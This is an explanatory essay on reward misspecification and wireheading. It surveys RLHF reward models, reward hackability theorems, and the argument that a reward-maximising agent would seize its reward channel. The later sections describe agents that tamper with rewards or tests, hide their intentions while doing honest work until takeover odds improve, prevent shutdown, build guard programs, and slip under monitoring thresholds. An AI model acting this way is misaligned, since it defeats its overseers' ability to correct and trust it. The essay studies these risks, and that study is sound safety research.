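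Psychologists disagree about the size of the bias. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people overestimate a feeling's duration more than its initial strength. *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) replied that Levine's group had left out contrary studies and miscoded others. The errors seem small in daily life. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people each evening how they would feel the next day. People could tell whether the day would be better or worse than usual, and they overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points out of 100.

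People are therefore good at predicting whether something will make them feel better or worse, but not as good at predicting by how much. This is a problem for a designer, since a reward function has to specify the amounts. If a robot gets 2 points for a tidy shelf and 1 point for an unbroken vase, it will break a vase whenever that gets it another tidy shelf.

The argument so far assumes that people have values before anyone asks about them. In *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, an economics lecture, Schilbach (2020) covers Nisbett and Wilson's work together with "coherent arbitrariness", a 2003 finding by Ariely and colleagues that valuations start from an arbitrary point but then remain consistent with one another. If people form some preferences only when they choose, they cannot report those preferences beforehand. The stocking experiment fits this description because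 the stockings did not differ in quality.

*People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments on "choice blindness" in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice. The experimenter sometimes shows them the face they rejected, and many still explain why they prefer it. Researchers have found the same effect in economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements, though according to the paper, people in other experiments have had reasonable access to the reasons for their decisions.

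Preferences that form at the moment of choice are a bigger problem for Armstrong's argument than ignorance. If rating something helps create the preference, the rating cannot be evidence of what the person valued all along, and whoever arranges the options can influence the result. The findings on political and moral questions suggest that the problem extends beyond trivial choices such as stockings. But people who defend a choice they did not make may still have had a preference beforehand, and it is hard to believe that anyone decides on the spot whether the firemen should live.

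### Whether people judge better afterwards

The argument also requires people to judge outcomes better when they see them than they could in advance. There is good evidence that people make mistakes in retrospect too. According to the Happier Lives Institute, transplant patients remembered their quality of life before the operation as much lower than they had rated it at the time, so the operation seemed to have helped more than it did. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice moved towards the position in the essay. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said their opinion had not changed.

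People also remember some parts of an experience much better than others. Under the "peak-end rule", they judge it mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes one of the experiments that first demonstrated this. People held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. On another occasion they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most of them still found painful. The longer trial includes more pain in total but ends less badly, so someone who judges by the peak and the end would rather repeat it than the shorter one.

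*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reports that the rule's influence fades after somewhere between three and seven weeks and is weaker for ordinary experiences. When people rated a whole day, the average of their feelings, weighted by duration, predicted the rating best, and the end of the day hardly mattered.

The study by Moeck and colleagues allows a direct comparison of foresight and hindsight, because participants also rated their feelings nine times during each day. On a scale from 0 to 100, their predictions of negative feelings averaged 29.5, as did their recollections in the evening. Their ratings during the day averaged 23.7. If the ratings during the day are the most accurate, predictions and recollections overestimated negative feelings by the same amount on average. Moeck and colleagues suggest that both draw on memory.

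Most of these errors concern remembered feelings, though. Someone who looks at a tidy room or reads a finished essay does not need to remember the outcome. The claim about judging outcomes is plausible when a person can take in the whole result at once, but much weaker when results take months to appear or consist mostly of experiences. Suppose a company rewards an AI assistant according to customers' ratings at the end of each long project. If customers follow the peak-end rule, the assistant could raise its reward by making the last day pleasant, however the rest of the project went.

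### How judgements become a reward

The standard way of turning human judgements into a reward comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper uses human judgement because people can recognise success at tasks such as scrambling an egg but would struggle to define it in terms of a robot's sensor readings. A person could reward the robot by hand, but training can take thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second program, a reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and used its predictions to reward the robot.

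Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts. In the second, people watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and say which clip is better, that the two are equally good, or that they cannot compare them. The third keeps adjusting the reward model to fit these answers.

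To fit the model, one needs a rule that links rewards to choices. Let rA be the total reward that the model gives to everything in clip A, and rB the total for clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(rA) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting works in reverse, by finding the rewards that make people's actual answers most probable. If people chose A over B in 73 out of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the difference is ln(73/27), which is about 1.

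Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the formula's result, so we cannot tell from the comparisons whether both clips are good or both are terrible. The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the difference in reward is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, since a tired person can press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. They assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%, and means that no probability can exceed 95%.

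The method taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip. This took 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. On eight standard tasks with simulated robots, 700 comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the tasks' own reward. Results on Atari video games were more mixed, and in Q*bert the agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of this game might be too confusing to judge.

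Experiments by Christiano and colleagues also show two ways a reward model can miss what people care about. The original robot tasks penalized using too much force at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because people cannot see those forces in a video, so their preferences could not reflect them. The other problem appeared in the table-tennis game Pong when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The early clips had not shown such play, so raters had no chance to mark it as worse. Collecting new comparisons during training helps because people can then judge what the agent has started doing.

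### How developers reward current language models

Developers still use this method. Van Roy writes that choice data have played an important role in the reward functions that guide modern AI products, and that the approach often works better than writing a reward by hand but remains prone to reward hacking. Developers also use written principles and automatic tests:

| Source of the reward | What people provide | How the reward can go wrong |
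| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | Judgements of sample outputs | Raters make mistakes, or the model guesses wrongly about new kinds of output |
| Written principles | General rules, which another AI applies to each output | The rules leave something out, or the AI misapplies them |
| Automatic tests | Programs that check specific results | The tests do not check everything that matters |

People can write down the principles behind their choices without knowing what those principles imply in every case. In Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, people write the principles and an AI judges how well each output follows them. If a principle is "avoid needless harm", the AI has to decide which harms are needless, so the reward depends on the AI's reading of the principle as well as on the principle.

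Automatic tests range from very direct to very indirect. If a model has to solve an equation and only the answer matters, checking the answer is almost as direct as rewarding a win at chess. Software tests are less direct, because a program can pass them and still be slow, insecure or impossible to maintain. Ignorance of values explains only part of this problem, since a developer may know that she wants a program that works on every input but be unable to try every input. This matters for Armstrong's diagnosis because the Qwen Team's 2026 review of its coding runs found tampering with this kind of reward.

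Longer outputs take more effort to judge, so developers may turn to AI for help. Van Roy describes one approach in which an AI compares two outputs and explains its choice, and a person only has to agree or disagree. In another, two AIs debate which output is better, and a person decides after reading the debate. Both save time, but the person is reacting to an AI's description of the outcome and may never look closely at the outcome itself.

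### How rarely an indirect reward is safe to optimise

An indirect reward is harmless if a policy that earns more of it never does worse by the designer's real values. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when this condition holds. They call an indirect reward "unhackable" if it does, and "hackable" if there are two policies where one earns more of the indirect reward and the other earns more of the intended reward.

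They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the intended reward is 1 for each clean room. Here is how two simpler rewards compare with it:

| Rooms cleaned | Reward for attic only | Reward for attic and bedroom | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
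| Attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The reward for the attic alone is hackable because it is higher for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer a clean bedroom and kitchen. The reward for the attic and bedroom leaves out the kitchen but never reverses the owner's preferences.

Whether a simplification is safe depends on the exact numbers. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each room. If the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, no reversal is possible. If she values the kitchen at 3 instead, the reward is hackable, because the robot gets 2 points for the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 to her, and only 1 point for the kitchen, which is worth 3. The owner therefore can't check whether her simple reward is safe without knowing the values she was trying to avoid writing down.

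If the robot can act with some randomness, even the reward for the attic and bedroom, which seemed safe, can favour a worse policy. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, which earns an indirect reward of 1 and an intended reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. Its average indirect reward is lower, at 0.9, but its average intended reward is higher, at 1.9.

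Skalse and colleagues proved a strict limit on indirect rewards for every environment of the standard kind with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, an indirect reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so we can picture policies as points in a space and each reward as a direction in that space. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. When all policies are available, there is always a policy at the end of that step. Considering only policies close to the best does not help, because small steps are still possible among them. If the agent has only a finite list of policies,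 however, there is always a useful, unhackable reward that differs from the intended one.

This is a strong result, but it shows only that a reversal is possible, not how bad it would be or whether training would lead to it. In the example, the robot that earns the most indirect reward cleans the attic and bedroom and skips the kitchen, which the owner might not mind much. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts cases in which a policy with a low indirect reward would do enormous good, and they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. They advise training with learned rewards in a controlled setting and checking the resulting policy before deploying it.

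The theorem implies that designers who do not know their values cannot rely on giving the AI a narrow task and hoping that their wider values will not matter. The reward for a narrow task is an indirect reward for everything the designer cares about, so it will almost always be hackable. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with the reward as a special case of the same problem, because a policy that interferes with the scoring is one of the policies available to the agent unless something prevents it.

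### When a reward treats means as ends

How much harm a small error can do depends on the task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies errors that arise because people's choices reflect both what they want and how they think they can get it. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

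The main example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it rarely succeeds. When it does, it reaches an instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward. After reaching the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

Suppose the terminal goal is worth 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state each time it tries. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. Its average reward is (100 − 1) / 102, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

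Suppose the designers mistakenly give the instrumental goal a reward of 5, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Moving on earns (100 + 5) / 102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever. This is the worst possible behaviour, even though the reward for the instrumental goal is only a twentieth of the reward for the final goal.

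A reward model can make this mistake without anyone intending it. The formula for comparing clips assumes that people add up only the rewards within each clip, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. They prefer a clip that ends at the instrumental goal to one that ends in the common state, because the terminal goal is then one step away. The reward model cannot represent this expectation, so it gives the instrumental goal a high reward.

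Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the reward model learns each state's long-run value instead of its reward. In the example with invented numbers, the instrumental goal is worth about 97 more than the common state in the long run, and the terminal goal about 99 more, so the model would treat them as almost equally good. More comparisons of this kind would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and long-run value, but even a small share of long-run value can keep the agent at the instrumental goal. With 95% reward and 5% long-run value, that goal gets about 3.9 per step, and the agent still stays there.

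Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The reward model gave high rewards for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on therapists' choices might reward each short success. Since a cured patient stops coming, the AI could earn more reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely.

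The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the final goal is hard to revisit and some step towards it is easy to repeat, but they have not proved this. They also doubt that real reward models mix reward and long-run value in exactly the proportions their definition requires. The problem may also be fixable. Van Roy describes a different formula for fitting the model, which adds the long-run value of a clip's final state to the rewards within the clip. Both are learned from people's choices.

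That fix would not require people to know their values better than they do now. The people who judged the clips of Montezuma's Revenge presumably understood that the ladder was only a way to reach the key, but they could not express this by choosing between two clips.

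## The argument that a reward maximiser would seize its reward channel

The agent that stayed on the top rung of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge had a badly designed reward. An agent with a well-designed reward could still have a reason to wirehead, according to an argument with four premises:

1. The agent is a reward maximiser, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring the most observed reward.
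2. Some of the actions available to it affect the reward channel.
3. Controlling the channel brings more observed reward than doing the task, even after subtracting the cost of gaining control.
4. The agent can discover this.

If all four premises are true, the agent will try to seize the channel, so critics have to reject at least one of them. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, questions whether training produces reward maximisers, but the argument still applies to any that exist.

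### A proof for the simplest case

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves the conclusion for an agent that can take over its reward without losing anything. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on what the agent observes. The agent discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

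The proof makes three assumptions:

- Some action, w, brings an expected observed reward of 1 in every state of the world.
- Actions that stick to the task bring an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1.
- The agent can take w in every state.

The action w is therefore worth more than any task action, in every state and for every value of γ. To see why, suppose the agent takes w at every step. Its total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can beat this because no single reward exceeds 1. If the agent instead starts with a task action and then does whatever is best, it gets at most r for the first step and at most γ/(1 − γ) for all the later ones. Since 1/(1 − γ) = 1 + γ/(1 − γ), starting with w is better by at least 1 − r, which is more than zero.

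This result is known as a dominance lemma because one option beats the others in all circumstances. It applies to the self-grading language models that the paper later tests.

The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. It assumes that taking over the channel is effortless, instant and certain to succeed, so even an agent with γ = 0, which counts only the next reward, would do it. The proof also depends on the limit on honest reward, because if the cleaning robot could keep the room at the maximum score by tidying, it would gain nothing from the photograph. Designers could try to remove this incentive by giving the maximum reward for any decent effort, but the reward would then no longer distinguish good work from adequate work.

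### How much a takeover can cost

Outside the lemma, seizing a reward channel would usually take time. Suppose the task gives a reward of 0.6 per step and a seized channel gives 1. With γ = 0.9, doing the task forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, and holding the channel forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If seizing the channel takes k steps without reward, the takeover is worth 10 × 0.9ᵏ. That is 6.56 for four steps and 5.90 for five, so the agent would accept a delay of up to four steps.

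With γ = 0.99, the totals are 60 and 100, and the agent would accept up to 50 steps without reward. With γ = 0.999, it would accept up to 510. In general, a takeover that requires k steps without reward is worthwhile as long as γᵏ is greater than 0.6. An agent with a longer horizon would therefore accept many more steps without reward for the same improvement in reward per step.

A longer horizon doesn't make the agent accept a lower chance of success, though. Suppose an attempt takes no time and succeeds with probability p, and people permanently switch the agent off if it fails. The attempt is worth p/(1 − γ) and honest work is worth 0.6/(1 − γ), so γ cancels out when the two are compared. The agent should make the attempt only if p is above 0.6, whatever its horizon.

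A long horizon does give the agent a reason to wait for better odds. Suppose the chance of success is 50% now but will be 95% in 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, an immediate attempt is worth 50 and honest work is worth 60, but working for 100 steps and then making the attempt is worth about 73. With γ = 0.9, the same plan is worth less than 0.0001 more than honest work. The patient agent does its job properly for all 100 steps, so its designers could infer little from a good record about what it will do next.

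### The delusion box

The lemma covers agents that receive a reward signal. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked whether agents with other aims would also deceive themselves. They introduced the delusion box that Hibbard later discussed. The box sits between the world and the agent, and at first it passes every observation through unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and writes the program that the box runs.

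Their agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the best expected result. Nobody could build one, because the calculation is uncomputable, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do if its reasoning had no practical limits. Ring and Orseau compared four kinds:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
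| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | How soon its observations meet a fixed goal | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | How many observations it predicts correctly | Produces a predictable series of observations |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it learns about its environment | Avoids relying on the box, which would block new information |

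The agents do not have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r the average reward without using it. A reinforcement learning agent that uses the box can expect at least P per step. An agent that does not use it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P), even if it would get the full reward in a world with no box. Using the box gives the higher expected reward once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box is there.

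The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence. Its payoff for success halves with each step of delay, so if real success takes ten steps and the fake version takes four, it will use the box once P exceeds 2⁴⁻¹⁰, or about 1.6%. This agent has no reward signal to seize, but it fails in the same way because its designers defined success by what it observes. Hibbard proposed defining success by the agent's model of the world instead, which requires the model to be accurate. He didn't consider this a special weakness, because an agent with an inaccurate model would already have simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

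Only the knowledge-seeking agent works as intended. Ring and Orseau concluded that it might be the best basis for a general AI, which seems too generous. A knowledge-seeking robot would have no use for fake observations or for a clean living room, and it might prefer to keep the room messy if that taught it more. Their result shows that an agent can resist the delusion box, but it doesn't show that an agent designed to do a useful job would resist it.

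They called their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs. They also assumed that the learning agents had already explored enough to find the box. This leaves open how an agent would discover that it could control its reward.

### How an agent could find the channel

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne tried to fill this gap in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen explains their main example in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number in the picture and sends it to the agent as its reward.

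The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera records. Cohen calls the first explanation the distal model, because the box is far from the agent, and the second the proximal model. Both fit the past data equally well, because the camera has only ever recorded the number on the box. But the agent will try to improve the world if it acts on the distal model, and to control the camera's view if it acts on the proximal one.

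The agent can find out by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, because the designers connected the agent to the camera. If the box explanation were right, the paper would make no difference. The agent does not need a flaw in its reasoning to conclude that its reward depends on what the camera sees, and a better reasoner would reach that conclusion sooner.

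This example matters for Armstrong's diagnosis because it assumes the designers know their values. The box measures exactly what they care about, yet the agent still has a reason to seize the channel, because the number has to reach it through physical equipment. When the interviewers asked why the designers couldn't just tell the AI to make the world better, Cohen replied that nobody has a convincing way to turn such a sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly, though he added that it might still be possible. Designers can therefore need an indirect reward even when they know their values, because they cannot build those values into a learning system.

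Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, listed the argument's six assumptions and estimated how likely each was to fail. His estimates concern very advanced agents whose developers make no effort to avoid the assumptions, and he deliberately made them optimistic:

| Assumption | Chance that it fails |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
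| 2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | 40% that it fails for at least 40% of agents |
| 3. The agent has no large initial bias against the camera explanation | 25% that it fails for at least 35% of agents |
| 4. The agent can test the two explanations cheaply | 30% that it fails for at least 30% of agents |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | 15% that it fails for at least 10% of agents |
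| 6. The agent can beat a weaker player in any winnable game | 5% that it fails for at least 1% of agents |

He gave a 10% chance that every such agent would violate at least one of them. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show where he thought the argument was weakest.

### Objections to the assumptions

An agent might do its job well without considering where its reward comes from. Cohen accepts this for chess, where trying to win is enough, but gives the counterexample of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 tries at each. To do well, it has to use its early tries to work out what earns reward. Many useful jobs probably require this sort of learning too. But an agent could work out which objects in a game earn points without forming a theory about the computer that counts them, so the argument depends heavily on which explanations the agent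 seriously considers.

Chess also shows how an agent could ignore the correct explanation of its reward. The theory that the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward is much simpler than one about a planet with a computer on it and a memory cell that records who won, so a chess program has little reason to consider the second theory. The same could apply to other narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Cohen expects this protection to disappear for agents that work in the wider world, since they need detailed knowledge of computers and cameras anyway. He also thinks developers would have little reason to confine a very advanced agent to a narrow problem, because it could identify useful narrow problems by itself. Developers could still choose to confine it for safety.

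One of the Hear This Idea interviewers suggested training the agent to reject the camera explanation. The designers could hold up the paper and press a button to signal that the resulting reward did not count. Cohen answered that the agent could adopt a slightly longer explanation, in which the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This explanation fits the new data as well as the box explanation does. He thought that enough such complications might make the agent dismiss the camera explanation, and that researchers should investigate the idea.

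Even an agent that takes both explanations seriously may have no reason to test them. Suppose again that the task pays 0.6 and a seized channel pays 1, and that a test costs one step's reward. If the camera explanation turns out to be right, the agent can then take over for free. Here is how probable that explanation has to be for the test to be worthwhile:

| Discount factor | Minimum probability |
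| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | About 17% |
| 0.99 | About 1.5% |
| 0.9999 | About 1 in 6,700 |

A short horizon is therefore one of the best defences against the argument, and Cohen recommends it. An agent that counts only its next five rewards would have to give up a large share of them to run an experiment. An agent that has stopped learning could not use the experiment's result. Cohen expects many developers to reject both options, because long-term planning and continued learning are valuable.

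Cohen also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the assumption about rational learning. Another possible exception is an agent that developers train for reward but keep close to an imitation of human behaviour. People rarely hold sheets of paper in front of cameras to see how it affects a reward, so a close imitator would rarely do so either. Developers already use this method for ordinary reasons, which may be why he gave the assumption a 40% chance of failing for a large share of agents. He expects the method to become much less useful once reward-trained systems outperform people.

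The last two assumptions concern what the agent can achieve once it favours the camera explanation. The fifth rests on the most questionable reasoning, since people may be unable to rule something out only because they know too little about it. People could also build a setting in which they know enough to rule something out. Cohen's Boxed Myopic AI would share a sealed room with a human operator and care only about reward it receives before the door opens. Tripwires would end the session if anything threatened the seal. He thinks this setup could give a theoretical argument against tampering, but that developers with no particular worry about tampering would find it too much trouble.

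The interviewers also questioned whether an AI could defeat people, pointing out that large groups have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that this is hard and made no claims about human-level AI. They then asked whether other advanced AIs could defend humanity. He replied that if those AIs are also reward maximisers, the strongest could offer the others maximum reward forever for not interfering, and none would have a reason to refuse. This reply doesn't apply to defenders that are not reward maximisers.

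Wireheading on a much smaller scale needs neither of these assumptions. For example, a coding model that can edit its own tests can control its reward without defeating anyone. Cohen includes the assumptions because he thinks an agent with long-term plans could not stop at editing a file.

### Whether a wireheaded agent would be harmless

Tomasik (2014) took roughly the view that simple reinforcement learners would have nothing left to do once they had maximum reward. They might wirehead by accident, as a light-seeking robot could by pressing itself against a lightbulb forever, but they would "generally just get stuck and accomplish little of importance". Olds's rat in the maze endangered only itself. If advanced AIs behaved the same way, wireheading would be an expensive nuisance, and designers would notice it because the work would stop.

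Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a capable agent would behave very differently, and compare it to a bear whose trainer rewards it with fish. As a cub, the bear does tricks, but as an adult grizzly it realises that it can take the fish out of the trainer's hands. An AI that understands its own computer could similarly work out that its past successes all ended with a high number in a certain memory location. It wouldn't need the experiment with the sheet of paper or any previous experience of tampering.

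If an agent set its own reward to the highest possible number, people might notice and switch the computer off. An agent that maximises reward over the long term therefore has an instrumental goal of preventing the shutdown. The computer also needs electricity and spare parts, so Bengio and colleagues think the agent might try to control much of the economy. Until it had a workable plan, it would hide its intentions and do its job only to avoid suspicion.

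The earlier example shows when this reasoning applies. Suppose that people never switch off an agent that does its task, but that an agent with a seized channel runs a 1% risk of permanent shutdown after each step. Holding the channel is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99γ):

| Plan | Total with γ = 0.9 | Total with γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the task | 6 | 60 |
| Seize the channel, with a 1% risk of shutdown per step | 9.2 | 50 |
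| Seize the channel, with no risk of shutdown | 10 | 100 |

The agent with the shorter horizon would seize the channel and accept the risk. Eliminating the risk would add only 0.8 to its total, so it would not give up even one step's reward to do so. This agent behaves much like Tomasik's robot at the lightbulb. The agent with the longer horizon would get less reward from seizing an unguarded channel than from honest work, so it would keep working until it could both seize and protect the channel. Its total could then rise from 60 to 100.

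The two views are therefore mostly about different agents. Tomasik's applies to agents that cannot plan far ahead or do not understand what threatens their reward. The argument by Bengio and colleagues applies to agents that can plan far ahead, understand those threats and are powerful enough to act on that understanding. This second kind is the worrying one, and it is also harder to detect in advance because it does not seize the channel early, as a short-sighted agent would.

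Ring and Orseau reached a similar result in a different way. In the second half of their paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. They considered a case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output a reward of 0. The original agent gets a reward of 1 as long as its program remains intact, so the best reinforcement learning agent acts exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. A goal-seeking agent would face a conflict because using the box stops it from seeing danger, so it might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

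An agent chooses between plans using its current beliefs, so it would not expect to prevent someone from unplugging it by editing those beliefs to feel certain of being safe. This answers the common objection that such editing would be an easier alternative to protecting its reward. Cohen gave a similar answer in the Hear This Idea interview, when a host suggested that changing a line of code must be easier than taking over the world. He replied that the agent might well change the code, but would still expect people to shut it down the next day unless it also prevented them.

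The host also asked whether the agent would stop at some reasonable level of security. Cohen replied that people try to avoid wasting effort, but an agent that maximises only reward has no reason to. If defences against comets would reduce the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it would build them. This holds only if nothing else in the design penalises effort or leads the agent to ignore tiny risks. Cohen did see one limit on the agent's activity, because an agent almost certain of perfect reward would avoid untried actions, such as taking apart its own computer.

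The same problem could arise inside an agent that has no reward signal. *Superintelligence and wireheading* describes a hypothetical AI with one module that rates plans and another that chooses the plan with the highest rating. If the second module became very capable, it might rewire the first to give high ratings and then protect it from repair. A commenter asked why anyone would train the choosing module to optimise for future ratings when its job is to make the current decision well. The objection is reasonable and fits the arithmetic above, since a module that considers only the current decision has no future ratings to protect.

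An off switch might not help against an agent that plans ahead. Cohen points out that it could create a second program to keep guarding the agent's reward channel after people switched the agent off.

He also describes a way to catch such a plan early. If designers never give a reward above 0.9, then an agent that predicts a reward of 1 for some plan must expect to control the channel. The designers could watch for such predictions and shut the agent down when one appeared. If they instead taught the agent to avoid plans for which it makes such predictions, a reward maximiser would look for a way to control the channel and give itself rewards just under the limit.

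## Experiments in which an agent could reach its reward channel

Besides imagining cases like the bear that takes the fish and the agent that holds paper in front of a camera, researchers have given real programs access to their reward channels and recorded what happened. An early demonstration in *AIXIjs* uses a small grid where one tile sets every later reward to about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the software can handle safely. The agent looked for ordinary rewards until this tile was within six steps, the limit of its planning, then went straight to it and did nothing useful afterwards.

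That agent behaved optimally for its reward. In a newer experiment, agents got stuck on their reward channel even though they would have received more reward by doing the task.

### A button that resets an agent's needs

Designers sometimes give an agent an extra, internal reward to help it learn. One kind imitates hunger, with a need that builds up over time and a reward for relieving it. An agent cannot relieve more hunger than it has, so this reward is limited, and some researchers have proposed it as a safer target than a reward that can grow forever. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether the limit stops agents from exploiting the reward.

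In the main task, DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. In half of the runs, the agent also has a reset action that sets all three needs to zero without affecting the key or the door. This is input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terms, because the needs are the reward function's inputs.

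Metoyer trained each agent for two million steps with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Each run started from a random seed, which counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time towards the end of training. Agents solved DoorKey on 71 of 80 seeds without the reset action and on 2 of the same 80 with it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, agents solved all 20 seeds without the reset action and none with it.

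In one version of DoorKey, the needs helped agents that had no reset action. Agents with only the task reward solved 11 of 20 seeds, and adding the needs raised this to 20. With both the needs and the reset action, agents solved only 1 of 20, fewer than with the task reward alone.

### Why the best policy presses the button and still does the task

The reward depends on a quantity called the drive, D, which is the sum of the squares of the three needs. At the start, D = 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75. The reward for each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it, so the agent gains when its needs shrink and loses when they grow. Over an episode of t steps, the rewards add up to

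(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ.

The intermediate terms cancel and the drive cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed D₀, which is 0.75. The reset action doesn't affect this limit, because it is only another way for the drive to change. Metoyer proved that the limit also holds when the agent discounts future rewards.

Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step and the agent immediately presses to reset them, for a reward of 0.75. If it then wanders for 16 steps without relieving any need, each need rises to 0.1 and the drive to 0.03, so the agent loses 0.03. A second press restores the 0.03 and brings its total back to 0.75. Later presses work the same way, so repeated pressing never raises the total above what the agent had after the first press.

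Reaching the goal at step t earns a separate task reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/640. The shortest solutions to DoorKey took a median of 17 steps, which gives a task reward of about 0.98, or 0.82 with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that presses the button and then solves the task can collect both rewards, while one that never solves it can get at most 0.75. Metoyer checked this by replaying solutions in 200 layouts of each task. With the reset action available, the best solution was worth at least 1.46 in every layout.

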